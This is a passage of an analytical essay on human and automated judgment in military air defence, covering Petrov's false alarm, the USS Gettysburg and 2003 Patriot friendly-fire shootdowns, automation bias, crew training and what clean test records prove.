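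The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In later interviews with *The Washington Post* and the BBC, he gave several reasons. He thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, because five would do too little damage and invite retaliation. The warning system was new, and he considered it unfinished. The alert had passed nearly 30 levels of checks, and he doubted that a real detection could do that in those conditions. Another group of operators had seen no missiles. Ground radar couldn't yet confirm or rule out an attack, because it could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon.

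Petrov's argument from the number of missiles is stronger than a hunch. Suppose that an attack and a false alarm were equally likely that night, that one attack in 50 would begin with five missiles, and that half of all false alarms would show about that many. A warning of five missiles would then be 25 times as likely to be a false alarm as an attack (0.5 divided by 0.02). These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. Soviet leaders feared a small strike aimed at killing them before they could respond, and anyone who thought such a strike more likely would have calculated a lower ratio. Petrov later put his confidence at about 50-50.

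Luck therefore played a large part. The usual explanation for the alarm is sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which could have caused a false report of more than five missiles. If the computer had reported 200, Petrov would have lost his best reason for doubting it. He also told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that colleagues trained to obey orders would have reported an attack. It is unclear how his superiors would have responded, because Petrov controlled no weapons and they could have waited for other evidence.

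Petrov had time to think, access to other people's observations, and a theory of what an attacker would want. The machine had no such theory. A current language model could produce his argument in seconds, partly because his story appears so often in its training data. It is harder to know whether the model would find an equally good argument in a case nobody has written about.

### The case for human judgment from a mistake

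In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment by describing a decision of his that went wrong. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the platoon and closing in. Snipers reported movement, a machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

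Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He still wants a person to make the decision, because the meaning of a scene in close combat often depends on context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers infer intent from behaviour and social cues, while a computer compares pixels with learned patterns.

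The firefight doesn't show that people do this well. A machine given the same reports would probably have reached the same conclusion as Ramos, and if no feed contradicted the others, it would have had no discrepancy to flag. The reports may also have been less independent than they seemed, because people who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to interpret any movement as the enemy. The case does show why agreement among sources is weak evidence when one has influenced the others.

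His argument about the child is better, but it only concerns how difficult such scenes are to read, and he gives no figures for how often exhausted soldiers read them correctly. He allows that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as high altitude and open ocean. People have recently made serious mistakes in both settings.

### The case against relying on people

Kevin Jon Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally. A fair comparison would be with frightened, tired people who have incomplete information. Events usually leave the plan when an enemy is attacking, so stress is likely to impair human flexibility when a force most needs it.

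In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and missiles at the carrier group sooner than the crew expected. The cruiser's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was faulty, and the sailors on watch did not know it. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group.

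Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so they did not expect to see any. The captain had noticed one sign that the plan was changing, when strike aircraft switched to air defence. This surprised him and he called his superiors, but he still did not correctly work out what was in the air.

Then a lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly tracks where a missile was supposed to be, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so a faster order could at best have prevented the second shot. But the crew had also targeted a third jet, and the situation remained unsafe for those five minutes.

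Investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also found that the crew relied too heavily on the ship's technology and failed to voice concerns. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists causes including too little joint training, weak backup for the captain and poor cohesion across the group.

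This is strong evidence against assuming that a person will catch the machine's error. It is weaker evidence for removing the person, because a weapon set to fire automatically on the same faulty identification might also have fired. TWZ reports that the identification problem also affected other ships, so automatic fire could have repeated the mistake across the fleet. More than 30 American warships had taken part in sustained fighting, and their crews presumably got many similar decisions right.

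### What is known about the Kuwait shootdowns

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 looks like an even clearer case of human error, but there is much less public evidence about it. *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* (Ryan) relays the first statement from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The command said Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the F-15Es during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

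The account of a single pilot comes from unnamed officials who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. One of them, quoted in The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the American jets. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) cites a source who said Kuwaiti forces were already on edge, soon after an Iranian drone had killed six American troops.

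Video appears to support part of this. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes unconfirmed but apparently genuine footage of an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) favoured an early theory that a Patriot missile was responsible, which the footage makes look unlikely. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot might then have seen what he wanted to see. But the former pilot found three such mistakes in a row hard to believe.

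Later reports have settled little. In June, Iranian airmen said on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion, a claim that serves their interests. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, noted that the single-pilot account was still uncorroborated. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses. The listing confirms friendly fire but does not explain what caused it, and no investigation findings on that question appear to be public as of early December 2026.

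An ally is known to have shot down three American aircraft by mistake, but it is still unproven that one pilot shot down all three. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether stress, a controller or bad data misled whoever fired. The incident is therefore weak evidence about human judgement.

In a 1994 friendly fire incident over Iraq, the pilots of two American F-15s looked directly at two American Black Hawk helicopters and then shot them down, killing 26 people. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports a preliminary finding that one American aircraft shot down another, an F-16, near the strait on December 4, 2026, after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats.

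None of these cases shows how a machine would have performed. Marta Bo, replying to Heller, disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. She is right that human errors don't establish machine accuracy, though a panicking crew is no safer because machines also make errors. A force has to judge both by their record in the conditions where it plans to use them.

### When to improvise and when to stop

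The best default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *q* be the chance that firing is right, *F* the harm from firing wrongly and *H* the harm from holding back wrongly. Firing has the lower expected harm when *q* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *H*).

Suppose a wrong attack on the ammunition store would kill 20 people in the market, and waiting a day when the lane was clear would lead to an average of 0.2 deaths elsewhere. The crew should then attack only if it is more than 99% sure that the lane is clear. Now suppose a ship's captain would kill two people by shooting down a friendly jet, and a missile that got through would kill 30. The captain should fire if the chance that the object is a missile is above about 6%, even though it is probably friendly at that level. These figures are illustrative and leave out the value of the ship, the law and the chance that another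 weapon stops the missile.

Investigators found that the *Gettysburg*'s captain made the wrong decision on the information available, and the ship's threshold for firing doesn't excuse him. But that threshold does show why "when in doubt, hold fire" is poor advice for air defence unless the crew can quickly reduce the doubt. For example, a ten-second radio check is worth making if the missile is 40 seconds away.

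For most planned attacks, stopping or withdrawing is the better default because the target will often still be there the next day. The law of war may also require it. The case for stopping is strongest when the crew can't explain what has changed, has evidence from only one source, or is too busy to check. Withdrawing is better than holding if fuel is low or the enemy can reach the holding point.

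Stopping an attack has drawbacks, and an enemy can learn to exploit the practice. If every drone turns back from markets, the enemy will put market stalls beside its ammunition stores. A commander can respond by reviewing the halted attack with more time and better evidence, while crews still stop immediately.

Crews should be free to improvise when the change reduces the use of force or stays within the existing limits. For example, an operator can send a drone around a town without asking permission. A new target, a wider area or a later attack should require a named person's approval and evidence from a second source. Both should be required even when delay would put people in danger, unless there is no time to reach that person. The commander should decide in advance how far the crew may go in such cases, because a crew with 30 seconds left will not decide this well.

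## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, about ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. After the first shootdown, commanders improvised a safeguard against mistaken launches, but it helped cause the second.

Much of the public account comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and helped assess the shootdowns. The reports of the Army's boards of inquiry are classified, so outsiders know them largely from the passages he has quoted.

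### Two modes and an inherited program

A Patriot battery's radar detects an object, and software tracks and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In *semi-automatic* mode, the software identifies threats but can't fire until an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In *automatic* mode, it fires at anything that meets its criteria for a threat unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, objects that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, because it gives operators few points at which they can influence a particular decision while the computer handles the rest.

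An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic for this mode came from Safeguard, a missile defence system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once somebody gave permission, the computer controlled the battle. This level of automation was reasonable because hardly anything friendly flies at that height and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are harder to tell apart.

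When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley's early studies had supported this guidance because they found the software too brittle to use against aircraft. The Army changed its position during the Gulf War of 1991, and crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step of an engagement. The Army regarded the results as a triumph, despite anecdotal reports that Patriots had nearly fired on friendly aircraft.

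*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that by 2002 Army guidance had made automatic mode the default for Patriot. The Army had good reason to want this mode for ballistic missiles, but in Iraq its batteries would be monitoring airspace full of coalition aircraft.

### The Tornado

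A Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, as the aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The pilot and navigator died.

The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and would have threatened the battery itself. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, reported to Parliament that the crew had followed its rules for self-defence but misidentified the aircraft.

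Friendly aircraft carry *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that British investigators suspected a power failure and that the equipment had seemed normal to the crew. The crew therefore had no reason to warn anyone that their aircraft might look hostile.

Ding's *Machine Failing* quotes Paul Scharre, who points out that earlier tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. The crew therefore had no prepared response when the system made this error.

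The crew's chance of catching the mistake is less clear, because sources disagree on how long they had. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two times may be measured from different moments. Ten seconds was almost certainly too short to question the classification, though a minute might have been enough.

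The battery's mode when it fired on the Tornado is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues write that a person confirmed the engagement in some of the friendly-fire incidents, with the system in semi-automatic mode. This probably includes the Tornado, because the launch at the F/A-18 was automatic. If so, having an operator in the loop did not prevent the shootdown. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but it connects the term with the battery's communications, so the term may only mean that the battery was working without its usual links to other units.

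### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but they couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look at each target.

About ten days after the loss of the Tornado, this arrangement failed in five steps:

1. Interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. No missile existed.
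2. The tactical director, the officer at battalion level who directed the batteries' fire, wanted to be prepared and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.
4. The first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor, which destroys a target by hitting it, switched on its own seeker as it approached the supposed missile. It found the F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

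Normally, the launcher setting determined whether a battery was prepared to fire, and the engagement mode determined whether it needed permission. Under the workaround, the launcher setting controlled both. An officer who believes a missile is coming will naturally order launchers to ready, and that order was likely to remove the safeguard just when the crew needed it.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | What happens when the system reports a ballistic missile |
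|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The system waits for an operator to authorise fire |
| Automatic | Ready | The system fires unless an operator stops it |
| Automatic | Standby | The system can't fire, but will do so once a launcher is ready |
| Automatic, with "Weapon Safe" | Ready | The system waits for an operator's consent |

The last row describes a later fix, the Weapon Safe feature. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), it requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. A crew can then prepare its launchers without also giving permission to fire.

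Better IFF equipment might not have saved the F/A-18. Hawley wrote in earlier papers that Patriot misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, but in his 2017 account the system was following a false track, one with no real object behind it. In that account, the interceptor hit the F/A-18 because the aircraft happened to be nearby. If so, a reliable "friend" reply from the F/A-18 would not necessarily have cleared the false track elsewhere.

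In response to the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile could often reach its target before permission came. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

### Two engagements out of eleven

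US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles, all successful by Hawley's count, and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Ding gives 25% (three of 12 incidents) because he includes an American F-16 whose pilot destroyed a Patriot radar after the radar locked on to the aircraft. That was also friendly fire, but the F-16 fired, so 18% is the better figure for Patriot's own shots.

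There were only nine real missiles, compared with about 41,000 coalition sorties. This base-rate problem makes that figure a poor measure of how often Patriot misclassified what it detected. The sample is also so small that one fewer mistake would have made the share 10%.

An Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. It criticised the training as rote drills that did little to develop judgment, and blamed developers and users for their "blind faith in technology". Yet a board also recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement of the F/A-18, reasoning that there was enough evidence after the launch to stop it.

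Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system. His objection is persuasive, given the board's own view of the training. The tactical director had not meant to fire. To abort the missile, the director would have had to notice the launch, work out that their own order had caused it, and recognise that the target was false, all while the missile was in flight. A reprimand for giving the order without checking the mode would have been easier to defend, but only if someone had taught the director what that order would do.

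### Three explanations

Hawley blames misplaced trust and poor preparation. Designers automated whatever they could and left the remaining work to operators, without finding out whether people could do it. After 1991, the Army's air defence culture prized fast reactions and unquestioning trust in the system, which encouraged automation bias. The Army also reduced training and put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

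Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, starts his account earlier, with how Raytheon developed the software. Under the "waterfall" method, developers write the requirements, then design, build and test the system in turn. Soldiers mostly try it near the end, when major changes are expensive. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot control interface was so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

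Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference, because poor identification left them little time or information to overrule the system. He contrasts this with the software the US Air Force used to schedule the 2021 Kabul airlift. When the number of flights overloaded it, developers in touch with users introduced several fixes within 12 hours. This shows the value of close contact with users, but a scheduling failure is much easier to recover from than a mistaken missile launch.

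The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that a chain of human and machine failures had to coincide for the shootdowns to happen. The board criticised the displays, software and operating procedures, and could not understand why nobody had properly fixed identification problems that had appeared in training exercises. It recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios that include surprises.

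The explanations overlap a good deal. Hawley also blames the waterfall method, and Ding relies heavily on Hawley's evidence. They differ most on whether better-prepared crews could have prevented the shootdowns, and four pieces of evidence bear on this:

- *The known classification fault.* Rigid development may explain why nobody corrected the software, but it doesn't explain why the Army failed to warn operators, which would have required no new code. This supports Hawley.
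- *The choice of mode.* In 1992, after the Gulf War, Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers of this kind of automation. The Army had 11 years to change its guidance and would only have had to return to its own rule from 1984. Feedback from a knowledgeable critic did arrive, and the Army ignored it.
- *The order to bring launchers to ready.* A tactical director who remembered the mode could have avoided the launch, even with poor identification equipment. Here Ding's doubts about training are unconvincing. But a consent feature like Weapon Safe would also have prevented the launch, and designers who knew how crews worked might have included one from the start.
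- *A later test.* The Army tried out new Patriot software with many fixes, and friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still all too frequent. The test unit had also failed to reach its training goals. This is good evidence that software fixes alone were not enough, but it can't show whether well-trained crews would have succeeded with the old software.

This evidence favours Hawley's explanation of why crews were unprepared for known weaknesses, and Ding's explanation of why so many weaknesses were still in the system when crews used it. Both explanations fit the false track less well. Ding accepts that it came from a relatively unpredictable interaction between radars, which developers would have struggled to find even with more help from users.

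### The Navy's approach with Aegis

Comparing two forces that use similar technology differently could help separate the effects of software from those of organisation. Kahn and colleagues try this with Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system. Both systems can identify objects automatically, recommend targets for people to approve, or fire unless somebody intervenes.

In their account, the Army relied more on automation, while the Navy relied more on people. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify an object, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns them that the IFF equipment may be faulty. The Army later tested adding a coordination centre modelled on the one in Aegis ships, because it had recognised that two people in a van could no longer manage Patriot engagements by themselves.

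The comparison is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of organisation. Aegis crews can separately switch on rules for querying aircraft, identifying them and removing false tracks from the display, which gives them some of the intermediate control that Hawley found missing in Patriot. A cruiser also has more people and equipment than a Patriot battery. Kahn and colleagues don't report how many engagements each system carried out or how many friendly aircraft came within range, so their study can't show which approach is safer. They acknowledge that the Navy's approach has failed too, most notoriously when the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

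The manual's advice can also be dangerous. It tells sailors to have other aircraft or ships check an object that doesn't answer, but to assume the object is an enemy if time is short. A crew that follows this advice may fire on a friendly aircraft whose reply it can't receive, even if the crew knows its equipment is unreliable.

### The *Gettysburg* as a test

In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Its combat information centre was staffed, and its captain decided to fire. If the Navy's preference for human decisions protects against automation bias, it should have helped in this case.

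The cruiser shot down a two-seat F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets. The cruiser's crew believed the jet was an anti-ship cruise missile. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, a US official said at the time that the carrier group had shot down two such missiles and two attack drones. A second F/A-18 had recently taken fuel from the first, and a missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

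Several sources of information had failed or weakened before the launch. Air Force Times (2025) reports that Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, was down for about three hours that evening. TWZ adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and had restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble, and the IFF equipment sometimes showed old data or failed to match replies to the right tracks.

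Investigators traced the *Gettysburg* error partly to a false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the absence of the expected "friendly" label was part of what misled the crew. In 2003, a Patriot crew was misled by the label "missile" on its screen.

As an illustration, suppose a crew considers a friendly jet and a missile equally likely, and the equipment never labels a missile as friendly. If the equipment fails to identify one friendly jet in 100, the probability that an unlabelled object is a missile is 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 99%. If it fails to identify half of them, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%. The screen looks the same in both cases, but a crew that knows about the fault has a much stronger reason to make a radio call before firing.

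Having more people helps little if they all rely on the same faulty information, but that was only part of the problem. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigation found that sailors across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but failed to challenge the decision firmly. It also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. The Navy had assigned enough people to catch the mistake, but they had not practised together enough to do so.

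The *Gettysburg* case therefore weakens the claim that the Navy's approach prevents automation bias, although it alone can't show that the Army's approach is just as good. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. A fair comparison would need the number of Navy engagements and the number of friendly aircraft that crews correctly spared.

The case also supports parts of Hawley's and Ding's explanations. As with the Tornado, people knew about an identification problem but did not tell those who had to decide whether to fire. In Hawley's terms, the crew trusted equipment that it was not prepared to question. Part of the fleet-wide IFF problem lay in the software, which supports Ding's explanation. A Navy officer told TWZ that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shootdown, and another described 15 new training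 initiatives. Doing both is sensible, but if such accidents become rarer, it will be hard to tell which remedy was responsible.

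## Training crews and testing systems for surprises

After an accident, instructors should add it to the exercises so that crews learn to catch the same error. For example, a Patriot instructor can show every new crew a friendly aircraft that the system has labelled as an anti-radiation missile, as it did the Tornado in 2003. But practising that case would not have prepared anyone for the F/A-18 shootdown about ten days later, which began with a false track and an order to bring launchers to ready.

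### Why drills on known faults fall short

A drill teaches a crew to connect a sign with a response. This works well for planned contingencies, and it can give the crew time in a surprise, as "abort and hold" does for a drone crew. But it doesn't help the crew work out what has happened. An unanticipated contingency may match nothing the crew has practised, or it may look familiar and prompt the wrong response, as when the second mate on the cruise ship took the wheel and made the swings larger.

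Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, give three reasons why normal training may not build the skills that extreme situations need. They take them from the engineer Jens Rasmussen:

- Instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody knows about.
- They may be able to predict a fault but not how the system will behave when it occurs.
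- An abnormal event becomes routine once it enters the training programme. Crews then see it as a single fault that somebody has found and corrected, when it is really one example of a whole class.

A force can therefore add each year's surprises to the next year's exercises and still produce crews who expect only the surprises they have practiced. Bainbridge concluded in 1983 that training for unexpected situations should teach general strategies, not specific responses.

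### What instructors can teach instead

A crew can learn to search for the cause of a problem without knowing in advance what it will be. Suppose a drone's display labels an object beside the ammunition store as a truck, but something about it bothers the operator. The operator can work backwards from the screen, checking whether the original video fits the label, whether a second sensor fits the video, and whether either fits what the crew knew about the lane an hour ago. The first mismatch shows roughly where the problem is. It also helps to ask what changed most recently, such as the software version, the radar mode or the units nearby. These habits work even when the object is something nobody predicted, such as a market stall, but the crew has to practise them until they are quick.

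Operators also need to know how the machine reaches its decisions. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which people managed imperfect automation if they were warned what kinds of errors it made and why, although automation that was right less than 75% of the time was worse than none. A Patriot crew would learn how often the system misclassifies aircraft, why it does so, and which conditions make errors more likely. The crew could then rely on the system in some situations and question it in others, such as when an object is descending towards a friendly air base. It is unclear whether even well-prepared operators can make such distinctions in combat, and Hawley and colleagues wanted much more research on this.

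Michael Brode's 2025 thesis, summarised in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, recommends training operators both with and without automation, so they learn when to override the system and how to work without it if it fails.

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include "unbriefed" surprises, which the instructor knows about and the crew does not. The instructor should write down beforehand what the crew will be able to see, when they will see it, and what a competent crew would do. Otherwise the review can easily turn into an argument about whether anyone could have known. The review should come immediately after the exercise and explain why each decision was good or bad. The next exercise can then present the same kind of problem in another form. If the first involved broken IFF equipment, the second might involve a frozen data network,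 because in both cases a missing "friendly" label is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

Some exercises should contain no fault. If every run contains one, a crew can get a perfect score by distrusting the machine every time. If only five of 20 runs contain a fault, an instructor can count how many of the five the crew catches and how often it needlessly overrides the machine in the other 15. Scenarios also become less useful with reuse, because trainees begin to recognise and game them after about three uses with the same group, Hawley and colleagues estimate.

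### What the Army found out about its crews

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent much of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents about the shootdowns, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train. The team found that units relied on the same kind of drill to teach crews to fight an air battle as to teach them to set up the equipment. A trainee could pass every task and still be "clueless" about the battle.

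The team also compared how long people prepared for Patriot jobs and for similar work elsewhere:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | about 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | at least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for flights between airports | 28 to 40 months |

More than half of the American enlisted soldiers' 19-week course covered maintenance. At 40 hours a week, that left fewer than 400 hours for learning to fight an air battle. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that entry-level expertise in any complex activity takes 5,000 hours of practice.

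These figures are a good reason to suspect that American training was too short, but they don't show how long it should be. They give the length of training but not how many mistakes operators made, and Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers train for the right length of time. Israel also gives its operators regular practical exams and takes anyone who fails off alert duty, which may matter as much as the extra months.

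Hawley and Mares report in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (2007) that the unit that tested the Army's new Patriot software after the shootdowns completed its training events but missed its training goals. A commander who checked only the training calendar would not have noticed the shortfall.

Hawley and Mares warn commanders not to confuse certified crews with qualified ones. In one battalion's programme, soldiers had 90 days to learn the basics, 180 to fight a medium-intensity air battle as part of a crew, and 270 to fight a high-intensity one. Hawley and Mares praise this progression from simple to difficult, but a crew that has passed the 180-day stage has shown only that it can handle situations that are what they appear to be. People in the units often called this certificate a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares recommend that training continue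 after the final certificate and that crews learn to coordinate and back each other up. In Army aviation, coordination training had worked about as well as keeping the same crews together, which is useful in an army that often moves people between units.

The Army has since tried other approaches. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a desktop program built around an invented air defence mission, in which events force the user to make decisions. The program used no classified information, so units can train on it almost anywhere. Soldiers' ratings of their own skills rose in all 11 areas, and the rise was statistically significant in six, but these ratings are weak evidence that they would decide better in combat. The Army also runs an advanced Patriot "Top Gun" course with an average graduation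 rate of 46%, according to the U.S. Army's *PTG Suggested Preparation Resources* (2022). The standard is evidently demanding, but units nominate individuals for the course rather than whole crews.

The two laboratory reports left open whether crews who practise with varied surprises handle a new one better than crews who spend the same hours on drills. An army could test this by training one group of crews each way and then giving both groups an event that neither had seen. Hawley and colleagues also left open whether operators should first learn on less automated equipment. Testing either question would cost little compared with a missile battery.

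### What a clean test record proves

If a system has a probability *p* of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* passes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. At any higher failure rate, the system would pass all *n* trials less than 5% of the time.

Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. For trials in which a friendly aircraft flies past an air defence system, the rule gives these results:

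| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Aircraft misidentified at that rate among 41,000 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 4,100 |
| 300 | 1% | 410 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 41 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 4 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, but the test can't show that. At two live trials a day, 300 trials would take five months and 30,000 would take about 41 years. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials. A tester who explains that failure away and counts only the other 299 trials will report a bound of 1%.

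The trials must also be independent. If a crew runs ten scenarios 30 times each, the 300 results may be worth little more than ten, especially once the crew recognises the scenarios. Ten clean trials only support a failure rate below about 26%. (The 3/*n* rule is slightly too high for such small numbers.)

Most importantly, the bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose the Army had run a Patriot battery for eight hours at a time, restarted it before each run, and tracked a Scud successfully in all 300 runs. Those results would have been good evidence about eight-hour runs, but the battery at Dhahran would still have failed after 100 hours.

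If a fraction *s* of real missions falls outside the tested conditions, the system might fail in all of those missions. The worst-case failure rate is then roughly 3/*n* + *s*, where *n* is the number of failure-free trials. With 300 such trials and 5% of missions outside the tested conditions, it is about 6%. Increasing the number of trials to 30,000 only reduces it to about 5%, so beyond a certain point testers learn more by testing under a wider range of conditions than by repeating the same ones. Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but the results apply only to the conditions that people included in the simulation.

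### Finding surprises before the enemy does

One remedy is to pay an opposing team to invent new situations. Such a team can find weaknesses the developers never thought of, as the Marines did when they hid under a cardboard box to creep up on DARPA's robot. The team should keep its plans secret from the crew and the developers, and get credit for every failure it causes. In a July 2025 memo, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for "force-on-force drone wars" in training, DefenseScoop reports. The Pentagon's later AI strategy includes Swarm Forge, a competition to find and test new tactics for fighting with and against drone swarms, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Opposing teams can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it will be, because they choose conditions that are likely to cause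 one.

Testers can also introduce faults deliberately, such as freezing the video for ten seconds, shifting the drone's reported position by 200 metres, or suppressing the IFF replies of one friendly aircraft in ten. They need a physical barrier between the exercise and live weapons. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which had an open internet connection, show the risk of testing without one.

Testing the crew and the machine separately can be badly misleading. Suppose the software misidentifies 5% of objects, and a crew catches 90% of errors in a classroom test. If the crew did equally well on the software's actual errors, the team would misidentify 0.5% of objects. But the objects that confuse the software may also confuse people, particularly after they have seen its label. If the crew catches only 20% of those errors, the team misidentifies 4% of objects, eight times as many. Only a test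 of the crew and machine together, with realistic displays, workload and fatigue, can reveal this. Such tests are expensive, and a force that can afford 20 of them and passes them all can only claim a failure rate below about 14%.

Staged fielding is a cheaper way to get realistic trials. The system first runs in the background and records what it would have done, while the crew works as before. Next it makes recommendations that a person must approve, and only later may it act by itself, in a small area. The first stage is particularly useful for air defence, because friendly aircraft fly past anyway. In a campaign like the one in 2003, batteries could collect thousands of trials within weeks. Few of these would involve real attacks, and they would not show how a crew behaves once it has begun to rely on the system.

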